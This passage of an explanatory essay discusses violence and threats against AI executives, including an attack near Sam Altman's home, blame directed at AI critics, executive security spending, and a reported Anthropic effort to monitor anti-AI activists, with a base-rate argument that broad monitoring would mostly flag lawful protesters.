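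Altman responded with a blog post in which he said fear of AI was justified but called for calmer language. He wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words". The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) noted that the attack coincided with a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*. A magazine's scrutiny of an executive's conduct is very different from a prediction of extinction, and a general appeal to soften rhetoric about AI can discourage both.

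Some figures in Silicon Valley went further and accused critics of AI of inspiring the violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The accusers lacked the kind of comparison needed to show causation, though the accusation isn't false just because it is convenient for companies that face regulation. Ward claimed that prosecutors were exploiting a mentally ill young man to score political points and win a billionaire's support. The prosecutor called accusations of special treatment "offensive and untrue".

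Companies have also spent more on protection. Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Amodei, more than four times his salary but a fraction of what Meta spends on Mark Zuckerberg. Lin's figure is for 2025, before most of the rise in threats. Ellis and colleagues found executives reconsidering how they talk about AI to a wary public. If fear of attack makes executives less willing to discuss AI's dangers, the public will lose a source of information about the risk.

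Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reported that Anthropic listed activism as a "global threat". A company that has received death threats has good reason to look for the people behind them, but it is hard to pick them out of a large population. Suppose a monitoring system identified all five attackers among 100 million people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. It would produce about a million false alarms, or about 200,000 for each attacker.

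Monitoring is more practical when it focuses on people who have made specific threats, such as the man Stop AI warned the police about. Monitoring all activists would mostly mean watching people who write to legislators and hold placards. Some of them might conclude that the companies treat lawful protest as an attack, which would make it harder for their leaders to persuade them that lawful protest is worthwhile.
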